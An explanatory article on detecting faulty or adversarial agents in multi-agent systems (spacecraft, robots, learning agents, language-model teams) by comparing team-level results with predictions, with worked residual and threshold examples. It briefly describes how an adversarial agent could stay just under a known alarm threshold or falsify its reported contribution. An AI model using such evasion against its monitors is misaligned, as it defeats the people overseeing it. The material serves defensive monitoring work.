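# Detecting a faulty or adversarial agent in a multi-agent system from team-level signals

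## The problem and its basic concepts

A multi-agent system is a group of robots, spacecraft, trained control programs or language models that share one task. One member can break down or be taken over by an attacker without giving any warning, but the harm may still show in the group's performance. To detect the problem from team-level signals, a monitor predicts how well a team with no faulty or compromised agents should perform, compares the prediction with the actual result, and treats a large enough gap as evidence that some agent is misbehaving. Identifying that agent is a separate and usually harder problem.

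### A case with five spacecraft

Five small spacecraft circle a sixth in low Earth orbit and photograph its surface to build a shared map. After two orbits, the map is less accurate than planned, yet all five report that their cameras, thrusters and radios are working properly.

The setting comes from *Information-Driven Fault Detection and Identification For Multi-Agent Spacecraft Systems* (Gupta, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), which simulates such inspections with a central computer monitoring the observers. Each point marked on the target's surface has a variance, which measures how uncertain the team still is about that point. A useful photograph lowers the variance of the points it shows. H is the sum of these variances, each weighted by the importance of its point, and it falls as the inspection proceeds.

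In the example, the team objective is H, which measures how well the whole team is doing its task. In other systems the objective may be a reward or a pass rate, where higher is better. A team-level signal is any quantity that the shared task defines, such as H, the change in H, the final outcome, or an agent's contribution. An agent's contribution is the part of the objective that a stated formula assigns to it. A local check tests one agent's own states, actions, messages or internal workings. The agent may run the check on itself, as with a gyroscope test, or a neighbour or a monitor may run it. In the example, every local check has passed.

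Suppose the plan has H falling by 40 units over two orbits, 8 from each spacecraft, but it falls by only 34. The residual is the difference between the observed value and the value expected of a sound team, here 6 units, or |1 − 34/40| = 0.15 as a relative difference. The threshold is the size of residual above which the monitor raises an alarm. A threshold of 0.10 would therefore lead to a detection, which is the decision that some agent is misbehaving. Identification is the further decision about which agent it is, for example spacecraft 2. An adaptive threshold is one that the monitor recomputes as conditions change, which makes sense here because the view of the target changes along the orbit.

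A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a fault. It raises a false alarm if, for example, glare off the target spoils everyone's photographs and H falls by 34 although all five spacecraft are sound. It misses a fault if spacecraft 2 delivers 5 units instead of 8, because the total is then 37 and the residual of 0.075 triggers no alarm. Delay is the time from the start of the deviation to the alarm. Gupta and colleagues misaligned the instruments of spacecraft 2 and 5 at 200 seconds into one simulated run. Their detector flagged spacecraft 2 after a reported delay of 1,100 seconds and missed spacecraft 5.

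A faulty agent deviates because of a breakdown or error and does not try to hide it. For example, a camera mount may slip, so that the photographs show the wrong patch of metal. An adversarial agent deviates on purpose and may adapt to the detector. An intruder who controls spacecraft 2 and knows the threshold of 0.10 can keep the team's loss just under 4 units in every reporting period without ever setting off the alarm. Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine when it may do anything, including sending contradictory reports to different neighbours.

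*Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, the International Federation of Automatic Control's standard list of definitions, defines "isolation" as finding the kind and location of a fault, and "identification" as determining its size and how it behaves over time. Work on teams of agents, however, often uses "identification" to mean finding which agent is responsible, as this section does above.

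### From prediction to culprit

The task has four steps: predicting the team's result, comparing it with what happened, deciding whether the gap is too large, and finding the agent responsible. *Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (Chow, 1980) similarly divides the work into a stage that generates residuals, which covers prediction and comparison, and a stage that makes decisions from them.

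Prediction requires a model of how the team behaves without faults. In the spacecraft case, the central computer simulates two orbits ahead, works out which points each observer should see, and computes how H should fall. Any error in that model carries into the residual. Chen (1995) points out in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* that no model of a physical system is perfectly accurate. Some mismatch therefore remains even without a fault, and it can cause so many false and missed alarms that the detector becomes useless.

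Comparing the team's result with the planned one is simple arithmetic, but the designer has to choose whether to flag only results that are worse than planned or also those that are better. A fault can improve the team's result. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Global Task-Aware Fault Detection Identification for On Orbit Multi-Spacecraft Collaborative Inspection* (Gupta, Nakka and colleagues, 2025), random disturbances to the motion of spacecraft 4 led to a better inspection than planned. Operators would still want to know about such a fault, since a spacecraft that has left its assigned orbit may hit another one.

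The decision step trades speed against accuracy. A detector that responds quickly to abrupt changes also responds to noise, as Chow noted, so designers often average the residual over time before testing it. For the team total, Gupta and colleagues give a rule of this type, which raises an alarm when the gap between actual and planned H, averaged from the start of the observation window, reaches a set value. Averaging delays the alarm. If a constant gap of twice the set value opens 400 seconds into the window, the average doesn't reach the set value until 800 seconds, because it includes the 400 seconds before the gap opened. The alarm therefore comes 400 seconds late. The rule also reacts only when H is higher than planned, so it would miss the accidental improvement just described. Gupta and colleagues' test for individual spacecraft uses an absolute value and catches deviations in both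 directions.

### Why watch the team's result at all

Inspecting agents one by one to find the one at fault is often impossible or impractical. The agents may come from different makers, run on different hardware, or be trained networks whose internal states nobody can interpret with confidence. A monitor can use a team-level signal without access to individual agents if it has a measure of the team's performance on the task and a prediction of that measure.

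Using a team-level signal also needs little communication, which matters over a radio link between small satellites. In the spacecraft scheme, each observer sends the central computer only its contribution to H, not raw images or a full record of its position and attitude.

The most interesting reason to use team-level signals is that they can reveal faults that other tests miss. Network monitoring is good at finding lost or late packets, but Gupta and colleagues argue that it can't detect an agent that broadcasts false data in well-formed packets. That false data can still affect the progress of the inspection. Signals taken from the objective also rank faults by their effect on the task, so a drifting sensor produces a residual if it spoils the map but not if nobody is using it.

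That last property is also a limitation, because damage that has not yet affected the task goes undetected. The same authors leave slow wear and structural damage to other methods. The gap is more serious with a patient attacker. *Resilient robot teams* (Bossens, Ramchurn and Tarapore, 2022), a review of fault detection and learning in groups of robots, describes cryptographic checks that can expose a hacked robot even while its behaviour looks normal. Comparing results could not expose that robot, because its results do not yet differ.

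### Why naming the agent is harder than raising the alarm

Detection is a yes-or-no question. With five spacecraft, identification has five possible answers if exactly one is bad, and 31 if one or more may be bad. A single total cannot distinguish between these answers, as the invented numbers in the table show. Each entry is the number of units by which one spacecraft lowers H.

| What happened | Craft 1 | Craft 2 | Craft 3 | Craft 4 | Craft 5 | Team total |
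|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything went to plan | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Craft 2 points its camera badly | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 34 |
| Craft 4 points its camera badly | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 34 |
| Craft 2 and 4 each lose part of their view | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 34 |
| Glare affects all five cameras | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 34 |

Four different situations give a total of 34, and in one of them no spacecraft is at fault. The example also assumes that contributions add up, but in practice they interact, since a second photograph of the same point adds less information than the first. Chow's reasoning starts from relations that hold among the parts of a sound system. When such a relation fails, some component involved in it must have failed. The team total involves every agent, so when it is wrong, any of them could be at fault. A deviation is identifiable when its effect on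 the observed signals differs from the effect of every deviation by another agent. From the total alone, the fault in craft 2 is not identifiable, because a fault in craft 4 produces the same figure.

More data does not always reveal which agent is at fault, because agents influence one another. The agent with the worst figures may be a sound one affected by another. Chen observed that one fault in a machine can push many signals past their limits at once and so look like several faults. Similarly, in a formation where followers steer by each other's positions, a disturbance to one follower spreads and distorts the whole formation. When agents average their estimates with those of their neighbours, one agent that supplies bad values also corrupts the estimates of sound agents.

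Mistakes at this step are harmful. Chow called it "cross-detection" when one failure is declared but a different one has occurred. If the operators blame craft 4 and switch it off when craft 2 has the slipped camera, the team's progress drops from 34 units to 26 and the fault remains.

### Three levels of access

How far a monitor can get depends on what it is able to see.

At the lowest level, the detector receives only the team's total. It can then detect a fault, within the limits of its model and its threshold, but it can't identify which of the five spacecraft is faulty from a single reading like those in the table. Detection is also harder when team members have overlapping duties, because the rest of the team tends to compensate for the loss of one member. In a simulation by Gupta and colleagues with sensor faults in spacecraft 1 and 2, the total cost showed no significant visible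 change.

At the next level, the monitor can see each agent's contribution. The rows of the table now differ, and the columns show which agent is at fault. In the same simulated run, where the total had revealed little, the test on individual contributions flagged spacecraft 1 at once and spacecraft 2 after 180 seconds. The test's reliability depends on who computes the contributions, though, and in this scheme each spacecraft reports its own. A slipped camera mount would not cause a spacecraft to falsify its report, but an intruder could claim the full 8 units. If the monitor can measure the total independently, it will find that the claims add up to 40 but the map has gained only 34. It will then know that at least one claim is wrong, but not which.

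At the highest level, the monitor observes each agent's actions, meaning where every camera pointed, which thrusters fired, and what each agent sent to the others. It can compare this record with the plan, recompute the contributions without relying on anyone's claims, and detect that craft 2 was looking at the wrong side of the target. This requires more bandwidth, more trust between the operators, and a model detailed enough to determine what each agent should have done. It also loses much of the efficiency that made team-level signals attractive. Actions still don't reveal intent, since a broken pointing mechanism and a hostile operator can leave the same record.

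### Where the problem arises, and where the residual comes from

The most literal multi-agent systems are teams of robots or spacecraft. NASA's CADRE project designed three lunar rovers to drive in formation and survey the ground beneath them with radar, so one rover out of place spoils their shared measurement. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, programs learn by trial and error to earn a reward, which they often share. One badly trained or tampered-with policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) can lower that reward for all of them. In federated learning, many devices train one model by sending updates to a server, and a few corrupt updates can damage the model. Teams of language models can also divide up a piece of work, such as writing a program, and when the finished program fails its tests, it may be unclear which model caused the failure.

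The residual is much older than any of these uses. Engineers traditionally protected aircraft and reactors by installing several copies of a sensor and putting their readings to a vote. The copies add expense and weight, and an idle spare does nothing for performance. Beard's MIT thesis, *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (1971), developed an alternative, a "detection filter" that runs alongside the system and produces error signals indicating where a failure lies. Chen credits Beard with the idea of replacing duplicate hardware with calculation, and dates the first general procedure for statistical tests on residuals to the same year. By 1975 there was enough such work for Alan Willsky to review it in *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems*.

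Researchers then turned to the weaknesses of the models. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, observed that all failure detection uses redundancy, meaning known relations among the measured variables, and looked for relations that hold up when the model is uncertain. Adaptive thresholds followed in 1988, according to Chen's chronology, for cases where no design could make the residual itself insensitive to modelling error. The field also came to include deliberate attacks, and IFAC's technical committee on fault diagnosis now lists cyber-attack detection alongside fault detection.

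Robotics researchers adopted the method, first for robots that monitor themselves and later, according to Bossens and colleagues, for robots that compare a teammate's movements with a learned model of faulty behaviour. In both cases, the residuals describe the behaviour of a single machine, whereas the 2025 spacecraft work computes them from the shared inspection task.

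## Computing a residual for each agent from the team objective

The team total can show that an inspection is behind plan, but not which spacecraft is responsible. Gupta and colleagues therefore divide the cost H among the spacecraft, predict each one's share by simulating the plan, and compare the prediction with what the spacecraft delivers. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and working through it reveals several cases in which the method would wrongly flag a healthy spacecraft.

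### The cost as remaining uncertainty

H comes from research on how to spread robots over an area. Schwager, Rus and Slotine (2010), in *Unifying Geometric, Probabilistic, and Potential Field Approaches to Multi-Robot Deployment*, proposed a general cost function for this task. Each robot has a sensing cost at each point, and a "mixing function" combines the robots' costs there. The total cost is the sum of these combined costs over all points, weighted by each point's importance. Gupta and colleagues use a mixing function that makes the combined cost at each point equal to the variance of the team's combined estimate.

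For a point s on the target's surface, the remaining variance is

H(s) = 1 / (1/w + 1/σ₁(s) + 1/σ₂(s) + …)

Here w is the variance before the inspection, which comes from an existing model of the target, and σᵢ(s) is the variance of spacecraft i's measurement of the point. The formula adds the precision (inverse variance) of the prior model to the precisions of all the spacecraft's measurements, then inverts the sum. H is the sum of H(s) over all points, with each H(s) weighted by the point's importance φ(s), which is between 0 and 1.

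In the camera model, variance grows with the square of the distance between the camera and the point, so a camera twice as far away supplies a quarter of the precision. If the point is out of view, the variance is infinite and the spacecraft adds no information.

Suppose that w is 1 and that every spacecraft with a view of the point supplies a precision of 1. With no observer, the variance is 1. One observer reduces it to 1/2, two to 1/3, and five to 1/6. The first observer lowers the variance by 0.50, the second by 0.17, and the fifth by only 0.03. Schwager and colleagues describe this shrinking benefit as a general property of such costs. Because of it, the total barely changes when one of several overlapping observers fails.

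The cost function also omits some factors. Schwager and colleagues note that their formula assumes robots with identical capabilities and can't represent one robot blocking another's view. Gupta and colleagues assume a basic colour camera and no environmental noise. In orbit, a blocked view or glare could therefore cause a false alarm.

### Predicting H from the plan

The software that plans the inspection also produces the prediction. It chooses orbits and pointing directions that keep the sum of H and fuel use low while the spacecraft stay within a safe region. The central computer simulates this plan to calculate the expected H and each spacecraft's expected contribution.

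Each spacecraft reports its actual contribution only after two orbits, which take about three hours in low Earth orbit. Gupta and colleagues report detection delays of a few minutes, so these presumably refer to when the residual crossed the threshold in the recorded run. Operators who received the data only after two orbits would learn of the fault later.

This kind of prediction requires a detailed plan, a model of the orbits and a model of the camera. Gupta and colleagues took all their expected values from simulation and left the user to judge what counts as normal performance on a real mission.

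### Dividing H among the spacecraft

H(s) is an inverse of a sum, so it doesn't split directly into one part per spacecraft. Gupta and colleagues get around this with a normalising term. If I(s) is the total precision at a point, they define

ψ(s) = 1 / I(s)²

and rewrite H(s), which equals 1/I(s), as ψ(s) × I(s). Since I(s) is a sum of precisions, H now splits into a part for the prior model and a part for each spacecraft:

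Hᵢ = sum over the points in view of φ(s) × ψ(s) × 1/σᵢ(s)

If there is one point of weight 1, the prior precision is 1, and two spacecraft each supply a precision of 1, then the total precision is 3, so H is 1/3 and ψ is 1/9. The prior model and the two spacecraft each have a part of 1/9, and these parts add up to H.

The term ψ depends on every spacecraft's measurements, so a spacecraft needs data from the others to update it. In their earlier paper, Gupta and colleagues propose updating ψ only at fixed, widely spaced times, while each spacecraft recalculates its own part of the sum often. Between updates of ψ, a spacecraft can compute Hᵢ without data from its neighbours.

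Holding ψ fixed can make the sum of the parts move in the opposite direction from the true H. Suppose spacecraft 1 gets a closer view and its precision rises from 1 to 1.3. The true H falls from 0.333 to 0.303 because the team now has more information. With ψ still at 1/9, however, H₁ rises from 0.111 to 0.144, so the sum rises from 0.333 to 0.367, an increase about as large as the fall in the true H.

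When the total precision I changes slightly, 1/I changes by −1/I², or −ψ, times as much. With ψ fixed, a small change in Hᵢ therefore equals the effect of that spacecraft's new view on H, with the sign reversed. The reversal does not matter if the monitor divides an actual change by an expected change, because both have the reversed sign. A fixed ψ thus gives the test a sound basis for small changes, even though the parts no longer add up to H.

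### The ratio of actual to expected progress

For each spacecraft, Gupta and colleagues compute the residual

|1 − (actual change in Hᵢ) / (expected change in Hᵢ)|

A spacecraft that makes exactly the expected progress has a ratio of 1 and a residual of 0. In the example with five spacecraft, craft 2 was supposed to deliver 8 units and delivered 2, so its ratio is 0.25 and its residual is 0.75. A spacecraft that makes either no progress or twice the expected progress has a residual of 1.

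Because the absolute value doesn't show the direction of the deviation, the monitor also keeps the ratio itself. A ratio above 1 means the spacecraft did better than planned, a ratio below 1 means it did worse, and a negative ratio means its contribution moved the wrong way. Under the basic rule, any residual above 0 counts as a fault. Noise would make this rule useless in practice, so Gupta and colleagues add an adaptive threshold.

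The residual can stay above zero after a temporary fault ends, because the expected and actual changes are both measured from the spacecraft's actual contribution at the previous reading. Suppose the plan has the contribution rising from 0 to 8 and then to 16. A brief fault leaves the spacecraft at only 2 at the first reading, after which it recovers and gains the normal 8 units. The expected change for the second interval is 16 − 2 = 14, so the residual is |1 − 8/14| = 0.43, even though the spacecraft is working properly again. This happens because the plan was calculated without the earlier shortfall, and recalculating it after each reading would remove the problem.

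The absolute value also flags unexpectedly good results, for which Gupta and colleagues give two possible causes. A controller failure can happen to move the spacecraft to a better viewpoint, or false signals from a neighbour can lead it there. In either case, the planner has the wrong position for the spacecraft and will start the next plan from it.

A random disturbance could beat an optimised plan partly because the planner also tries to save fuel, so it may pass over a better viewpoint that takes too much fuel to reach. The planner may also fail to find the best arrangement. Schwager and colleagues proved that spreading robots out requires a nonconvex cost function, which can have several local minima. A method that moves step by step towards lower cost can stop at one of these even when a better one exists elsewhere.

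### Two spacecraft and two points

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the residual with an example small enough to recompute. Two spacecraft, at −1.5 and +1.5, move along a straight line. The two points to inspect lie on opposite sides of the line, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and have equal weight. There is no prior information, and the variance of a measurement equals the squared distance. Each spacecraft has orders to move 0.10 towards the centre.

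Spacecraft 1 starts at a squared distance of 1.25 from the nearer point and 7.25 from the farther one, so it supplies precisions of 0.80 and 0.14. Spacecraft 2 starts at the mirror-image position, so each point has a total precision of 0.94, and H is 1.07. The derivative of H with respect to spacecraft 1's position is −0.418, so a step of 0.10 should lower H by about 0.042.

The first fault is a thruster bias that makes spacecraft 1 move 0.15 instead of 0.10. Gupta and colleagues estimate both the expected and the actual change as slope times step, so the slope cancels, leaving a ratio of 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 and a residual of 0.5. The second fault leaves the camera on spacecraft 2 with only 70% of its precision. They multiply the expected change by 0.7, which gives a ratio of 0.7 and a residual of 0.3. In both cases, the fault-free spacecraft has a residual of 0.

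These figures assume that H is linear over the step. If spacecraft 2 stays still and H is computed exactly, a step of 0.10 by spacecraft 1 lowers H by 0.0387 and a step of 0.15 lowers it by 0.0557, so the ratio is 1.44 and the residual is 0.44. The difference doesn't affect this alarm, but an approximate prediction creates a residual of its own. A monitor that predicted the change from the slope and then measured the true change in H would give a fault-free spacecraft a residual of 0.07.

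Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ratio immediately reveals the type of fault, with values above 1 for actuators (the thrusters and motors that move the spacecraft) and values below 1 for sensors, but in the example a ratio below 1 fits either fault. If a weak thruster moves spacecraft 1 by 0.07 instead of 0.10, the ratio is again 0.7 and the residual 0.3, the same as for the degraded camera. Their formulas allow for such under-actuation. A ratio above 1 may point to an actuator under the example's assumptions. When the ratio is below 1, the monitor would need something else to tell the two faults apart, such as a measurement of where the spacecraft ended up.

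Another weakness of the camera-fault figure is that it compares a step made entirely with a sound camera to one made entirely with a degraded camera. The general definition of the residual instead compares readings before and after the step, so the result depends on when the camera degraded. If the camera drops to 70% during the step and ψ stays fixed, H₂ falls from 0.533 to 0.402 instead of rising to 0.574 as planned. The ratio is then −3.2 and the residual 4.2, far above the 0.3 in the example. By the same calculation, a camera that loses about 2% of its precision during the step gives a ratio of 0.7. A ratio of 0.7 could therefore mean either a slight camera fault or a thruster that delivers 30% too little thrust.

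### The gap in the theorem

Gupta and colleagues also state a theorem for proving that spacecraft i is faulty. It requires that the expected change in Hᵢ is not zero, that any two spacecraft contribute differently to at least one point, and that in normal operation the actual change in Hᵢ stays within a known error ε of the expected change. Under these conditions, spacecraft i is faulty if the residual exceeds some value greater than ε.

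The trouble is that ε limits the error in the change, while the residual divides that error by the expected change. The proof itself contains the correct limit for a sound spacecraft:

residual ≤ ε / |expected change in Hᵢ|

However, the proof then compares the residual with ε alone, which is valid only if the expected change is at least 1.

In the two-spacecraft example, the expected change is about 0.042 in magnitude. If normal errors can reach 0.01, a sound spacecraft can have a residual of 0.01/0.042, or about 0.24. With a threshold of 0.02, which the theorem allows, this spacecraft would count as proven faulty. The problem is worse when less progress is expected. On a stretch of orbit where a spacecraft should see little new, the expected change approaches zero, and even a small error produces a large residual.

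When the expected change is larger than 1, the theorem's threshold is instead too high, so it can miss faults. Suppose a spacecraft should deliver 8 units with a normal error of at most 0.5. A sound spacecraft then has a residual of at most 0.5/8, or about 0.06, but the theorem's threshold for a fault is 0.5. A spacecraft that delivers only 5 units has a residual of 0.375, which is below the threshold even though its shortfall is six times the largest normal error.

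To fix the alarm, a designer can compare the residual with ε divided by the expected change, or compare the unscaled difference with ε. The designer also has to exclude intervals in which the expected change is close to zero. These changes don't fix the theorem's further claim that the alarm identifies the faulty spacecraft.

### How one spacecraft's fault reaches another's figures

According to the theorem, any deviation in Hᵢ comes from spacecraft i, because each spacecraft contributes to the points in its own pattern. But Hᵢ contains ψ, which includes the measurements of every spacecraft that sees the same point.

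In the example with one point, a prior precision of 1 and two spacecraft of precision 1, both contributions were 1/9. If spacecraft 2 then goes blind, the total precision drops from 3 to 2, and ψ rises from 1/9 to 1/4 at its next update. The contribution of spacecraft 2 correctly falls to zero, but the contribution of spacecraft 1 rises from 1/9 to 1/4, although nothing about spacecraft 1 has changed. A monitor that flags improvements as well as losses would flag both spacecraft.

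The two spacecraft in this example contribute identically, which violates the theorem's second condition. The paper's example meets that condition because each spacecraft is close to a different point, but the same thing happens there. The table shows the ratios for different faults, calculated from the slope as in the paper. Where ψ is updated, the calculation uses its value after the camera has degraded.

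| Fault | Treatment of ψ | Ratio for craft 1 | Ratio for craft 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft 1 moves 0.15 instead of 0.10 | Fixed | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Craft 1 moves 0.07 instead of 0.10 | Fixed | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Craft 2's camera is at 70% | Fixed | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Craft 2's camera is at 70% | Updated | 1.19 | 1.20 |

In the last row, the faulty spacecraft appears to be doing better than planned, and the healthy one looks almost the same. When the camera degrades, the team has less information about both points, so each additional unit of precision lowers H by more. This increase outweighs the camera's 30% loss. The paper's rule for fault types therefore assigns actuator faults to both spacecraft.

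If ψ is fixed between updates, a fault affects only the faulty spacecraft's figures until the next update, which spreads the effect to every spacecraft that shares a point with it. A safer design would take ψ from the simulated plan for both the expected and the actual contribution, so that a real fault can't alter it. The contributions would then be useful only for comparison with the plan and would not add up to the true H.

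Gupta and colleagues call Hᵢ the spacecraft's marginal contribution, which usually means what the team would lose without that spacecraft, but Hᵢ can be much smaller than that loss. With two spacecraft, removing one raises H from 1/3 to 1/2, a loss of 1/6, while Hᵢ is 1/9. The gap is wider when one spacecraft supplies most of the information. If a single camera of precision 9 adds to a prior precision of 1, removing it raises H from 0.1 to 1, a loss of 0.9, while its Hᵢ is 9/100 = 0.09.

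For a single point, Hᵢ equals the true loss multiplied by the share of the precision that comes from other sources. It therefore understates the loss most for the spacecraft on which the team most depends. Hᵢ can even fall when a camera improves. With a prior precision of 1, it is 0.25 for a lone camera of precision 1 but 0.09 for one of precision 9. Methods that remove an agent, or simulate its removal, measure the loss directly.

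### What happened to the total and the contributions in simulation

Gupta and colleagues tested the division of H in simulated formations of one, two and four spacecraft. They spread 5,000 points evenly over a sphere and gave each spacecraft a cone-shaped field of view. Every run had one faulty spacecraft. To simulate an actuator fault, they added noise or a constant error to that spacecraft's position and velocity partway through the run. To simulate a sensor fault, they rotated its camera out of alignment so that fewer points were in view.

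After an actuator fault, the total H stayed fairly stable while the faulty spacecraft's cost deviated from its expected course. The effect on that spacecraft's own figures was clearer in the larger formations. After a sensor fault, H rose at first in the one-spacecraft run. In the runs with two and four spacecraft, H stayed fairly smooth, although the faulty spacecraft's contribution fell.

Overlapping views can't explain the stable total in the run with a single spacecraft, since it had no teammates to make up for its fault. Gupta and colleagues attribute the stability to averaging over many points. In an invented example of this effect, all 5,000 points have a prior variance of 1, and one spacecraft observes 200 of them with a precision of 1. H is then 4,800 + 100 = 4,900. If the spacecraft can no longer observe any points, H rises 2% to 5,000, while the spacecraft's contribution falls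 from 50 to zero.

Redundancy weakens the signal further. If five such spacecraft all look at the same 200 points, H is about 4,833, and losing one raises it to 4,840. An ordinary prediction error could easily hide this 0.14% increase, but the blind spacecraft's contribution still falls to zero. This is the strongest argument for computing a residual for each agent, and the simulations support it.

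Their account of these runs is confusing because their terms change meaning. They introduce the "centralized" cost as the total for the whole team, but when discussing the plots they call the total "global" and use "centralized" for the cost of a single spacecraft. They then conclude that global metrics are more sensitive and better suited to finding the faulty agent, which contradicts their description of the plots unless "global" has changed meaning again. They also write that every spacecraft's contribution dropped to zero in the sensor-fault runs because the spacecraft could no longer see any points. That makes sense for the faulty spacecraft in each run but not for the others.

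The task in these runs was also easier than it might be in orbit, because a camera that sees nothing is an easy fault to find. Gupta and colleagues applied no threshold, so the plots show that a contribution changed but not how often an alarm would have been correct.

### Other sources of an expected value

The spacecraft method can simulate its expected values because the designers know the orbits, the cameras and the plan. For the many teams without such a model, a monitor can take its expected value from the schedule, past runs or a learned estimate of progress.

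*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Cline, Macaranas and Farzan, 2026) describes a monitor to which each robot reports the completed fraction of its task, measured for example by distance covered or items inspected. The expected rate of progress comes from the schedule if the software that assigns the tasks supplies one. Otherwise, the monitor uses the robot's recent rate. This needs less information, but a robot that slows down gradually also lowers its own expected rate.

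Their residual is the difference between the reported progress and a one-step-ahead prediction. They square it and divide it by the variance expected for a healthy robot. If the predicted progress is 0.40, the reported progress is 0.38 and the expected standard deviation is 0.01, the result is (0.02/0.01)² = 4. The average for a healthy robot should be about 1, and the designers adjust the noise settings on healthy runs until it is. Because they divide by the expected noise rather than the expected change, the result doesn't become very large when a robot has little progress to make. This avoids the weakness that undermines the spacecraft theorem.

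Cline and colleagues tested the method in simulation with four robots and three tasks. When they lowered one robot's progress rate, the detector raised an alarm after 8 steps. Its accuracy rose with the size of the drop, from 20% at 0.024 to 76% at 0.036 and 96% at 0.040. In the run with the 8-step alarm, three robots had one task each and the fourth was a spare, so there was no shared result to divide among them. Cline and colleagues leave tasks that need several robots for future work.

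One can estimate an expected value from past runs, without a model of the task. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, record a trained agent's rewards over many episodes (complete attempts at a task) and test whether new rewards are lower. They estimate the average and variance of the reward at each time step, and how strongly rewards at different steps are correlated. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, these correlations lasted for hundreds of steps.

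Greenberg and Mannor use the correlations and variances to weight the reward at each step. Suppose an episode has two independent steps, with reward variances of 1 and 9. Their test gives the noisier step one-ninth the weight of the other, so an equal drop in both rewards stands out 1.67 times as clearly against the noise as it would in a plain average. They proved that this weighting is the best possible for a uniform drop if the rewards follow a normal distribution. The test also works partway through an episode, so the monitor needn't wait for the final score.

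The method needs a set of reference episodes and a program that no longer changes. Greenberg and Mannor used up to 10,000 episodes, although 300 gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah. Retraining the program or legitimately changing the task makes the reference set out of date. Greenberg and Mannor developed the test for a single agent but note that it applies to any signal that repeats in episodes, which would include a reward shared by a team. The test would then produce a single residual for the whole team rather than one for each agent.

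The monitor can also use a learned value function, which is a model, usually a neural network, that estimates from the current situation how much reward is still to come. The monitor compares this estimate with the normal value for that stage.

In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) apply a simpler version of the idea to robots controlled by a neural network that takes in camera images and written instructions. They trained a linear formula to estimate, from the network's internal activity, what fraction of the task remains. This is a local check because it uses the robot's internal workings, but its expected value has the same form as a team-level one. If successful runs last 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. If the formula gives 0.8, the robot is behind by 0.3 of the task.

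The training needs only successful runs, 300 of them in the simulated tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a failed run scored higher than a successful one about 79% of the time in simulation and 78% on real robots, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike the spacecraft test, this monitor ignores robots that are ahead of schedule, so it would miss a fault that sped up the task.

The accuracy of a learned estimate can also depend on what it is asked to judge. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of models that score robots' work, reports that one of them, RoboReward, judges completed runs well but is weakest at detecting regressions, where a robot loses progress it had already made. A monitor that has to raise an alarm during the task needs to detect these regressions.

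## Setting the threshold

Even a healthy spacecraft never matches its predicted behavior exactly, so the monitor needs a rule for how large a residual to tolerate. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms from noise but lets more faults go unnoticed. The simplest rule applies the same threshold to every reading. More elaborate rules add up evidence over several readings or recompute the threshold as the task changes.

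### Fixed thresholds

Designers usually set a fixed threshold at the mean residual of a team working normally plus κ standard deviations. Patel and Raj (2025), in *Second Order State Hallucinations for Adversarial Attack Mitigation in Formation Control*, do this for five agents holding a formation. Each agent predicts its neighbours' positions, adds up the gaps between the predicted and broadcast positions, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds the threshold, with κ between 3 and 5.

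The false alarm rate varies widely across that range. Suppose a monitor checks 20 agents once a minute, or 28,800 checks a day. If the noise is normal and independent from one reading to the next, a sound agent's residual lies more than three standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, in 0.27% of checks. With κ = 3, the monitor therefore raises about 78 false alarms a day. Cutting this to one a day requires a κ of about 4.1.

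The table shows how much a higher limit delays detection. The delays are averages for a fault that shifts one agent's residual by a constant amount.

| κ | False alarms among 20 agents | Wait for a shift of 1 standard deviation | Wait for a shift of 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78 a day | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 1.8 a day | 12 hours | 6 minutes |
| 4.14 | 1 a day | 20 hours | 8 minutes |
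| 5 | 1 in two months | 22 days | 44 minutes |

Cutting false alarms from 78 a day to one delays detection of the larger fault by only six minutes, but it increases the time to detect the smaller fault from under an hour to most of a day.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the noise is normally distributed. A Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom looks similar near the middle but produces more extreme values. With that noise, a κ of 3 gives about 340 false alarms a day, and a κ of 4.14 gives 89 instead of one. If successive readings are positively correlated rather than independent, the false alarms come in bursts, but their daily average stays the same.

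A designer can avoid assuming a distribution by setting the threshold from readings recorded while all agents were working properly. But finding a threshold that only one such reading in 28,800 exceeds takes several times that many readings.

Another option is to calculate the threshold from known noise levels. Doostmohammadian and Rabiee (2026), in *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems*, do this for automated vehicles that track human-driven ones and check their own sensors. This is a local check, but its threshold works the same way as one for a team-level residual. They use the noise in the driving and in the measurements to derive an upper bound Φ on the variance of a fault-free sensor's residual. The designer picks a false-alarm rate, and a formula gives the threshold, which is 2Φ for a rate of about 5% and 3Φ for 0.3%.

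The formula uses Φ as a standard deviation, but Φ is an upper bound on the variance. In Doostmohammadian and Rabiee's simulation, Φ is 0.521, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.72, so the limit of 2Φ is only 1.44 standard deviations. If the true variance were as large as Φ, about 15% of sound readings would exceed the limit instead of 5%. The true variance may be smaller, but the designer still doesn't get the chosen false-alarm rate. They also describe a residual above 2Φ as more than 95% likely to be a fault. But 95% is the share of sound readings below the limit, not the chance that a flagged agent is bad.

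### Tests that add up evidence

A small, lasting fault affects every reading, even if no single reading stands out. Doostmohammadian and Rabiee therefore offer a second test, which squares the last T residuals, divides each square by Φ and adds the results. Here they correctly use Φ as a variance. For a working sensor with independent readings and variance Φ, the sum over 15 readings averages 15 and exceeds 25 only 5% of the time.

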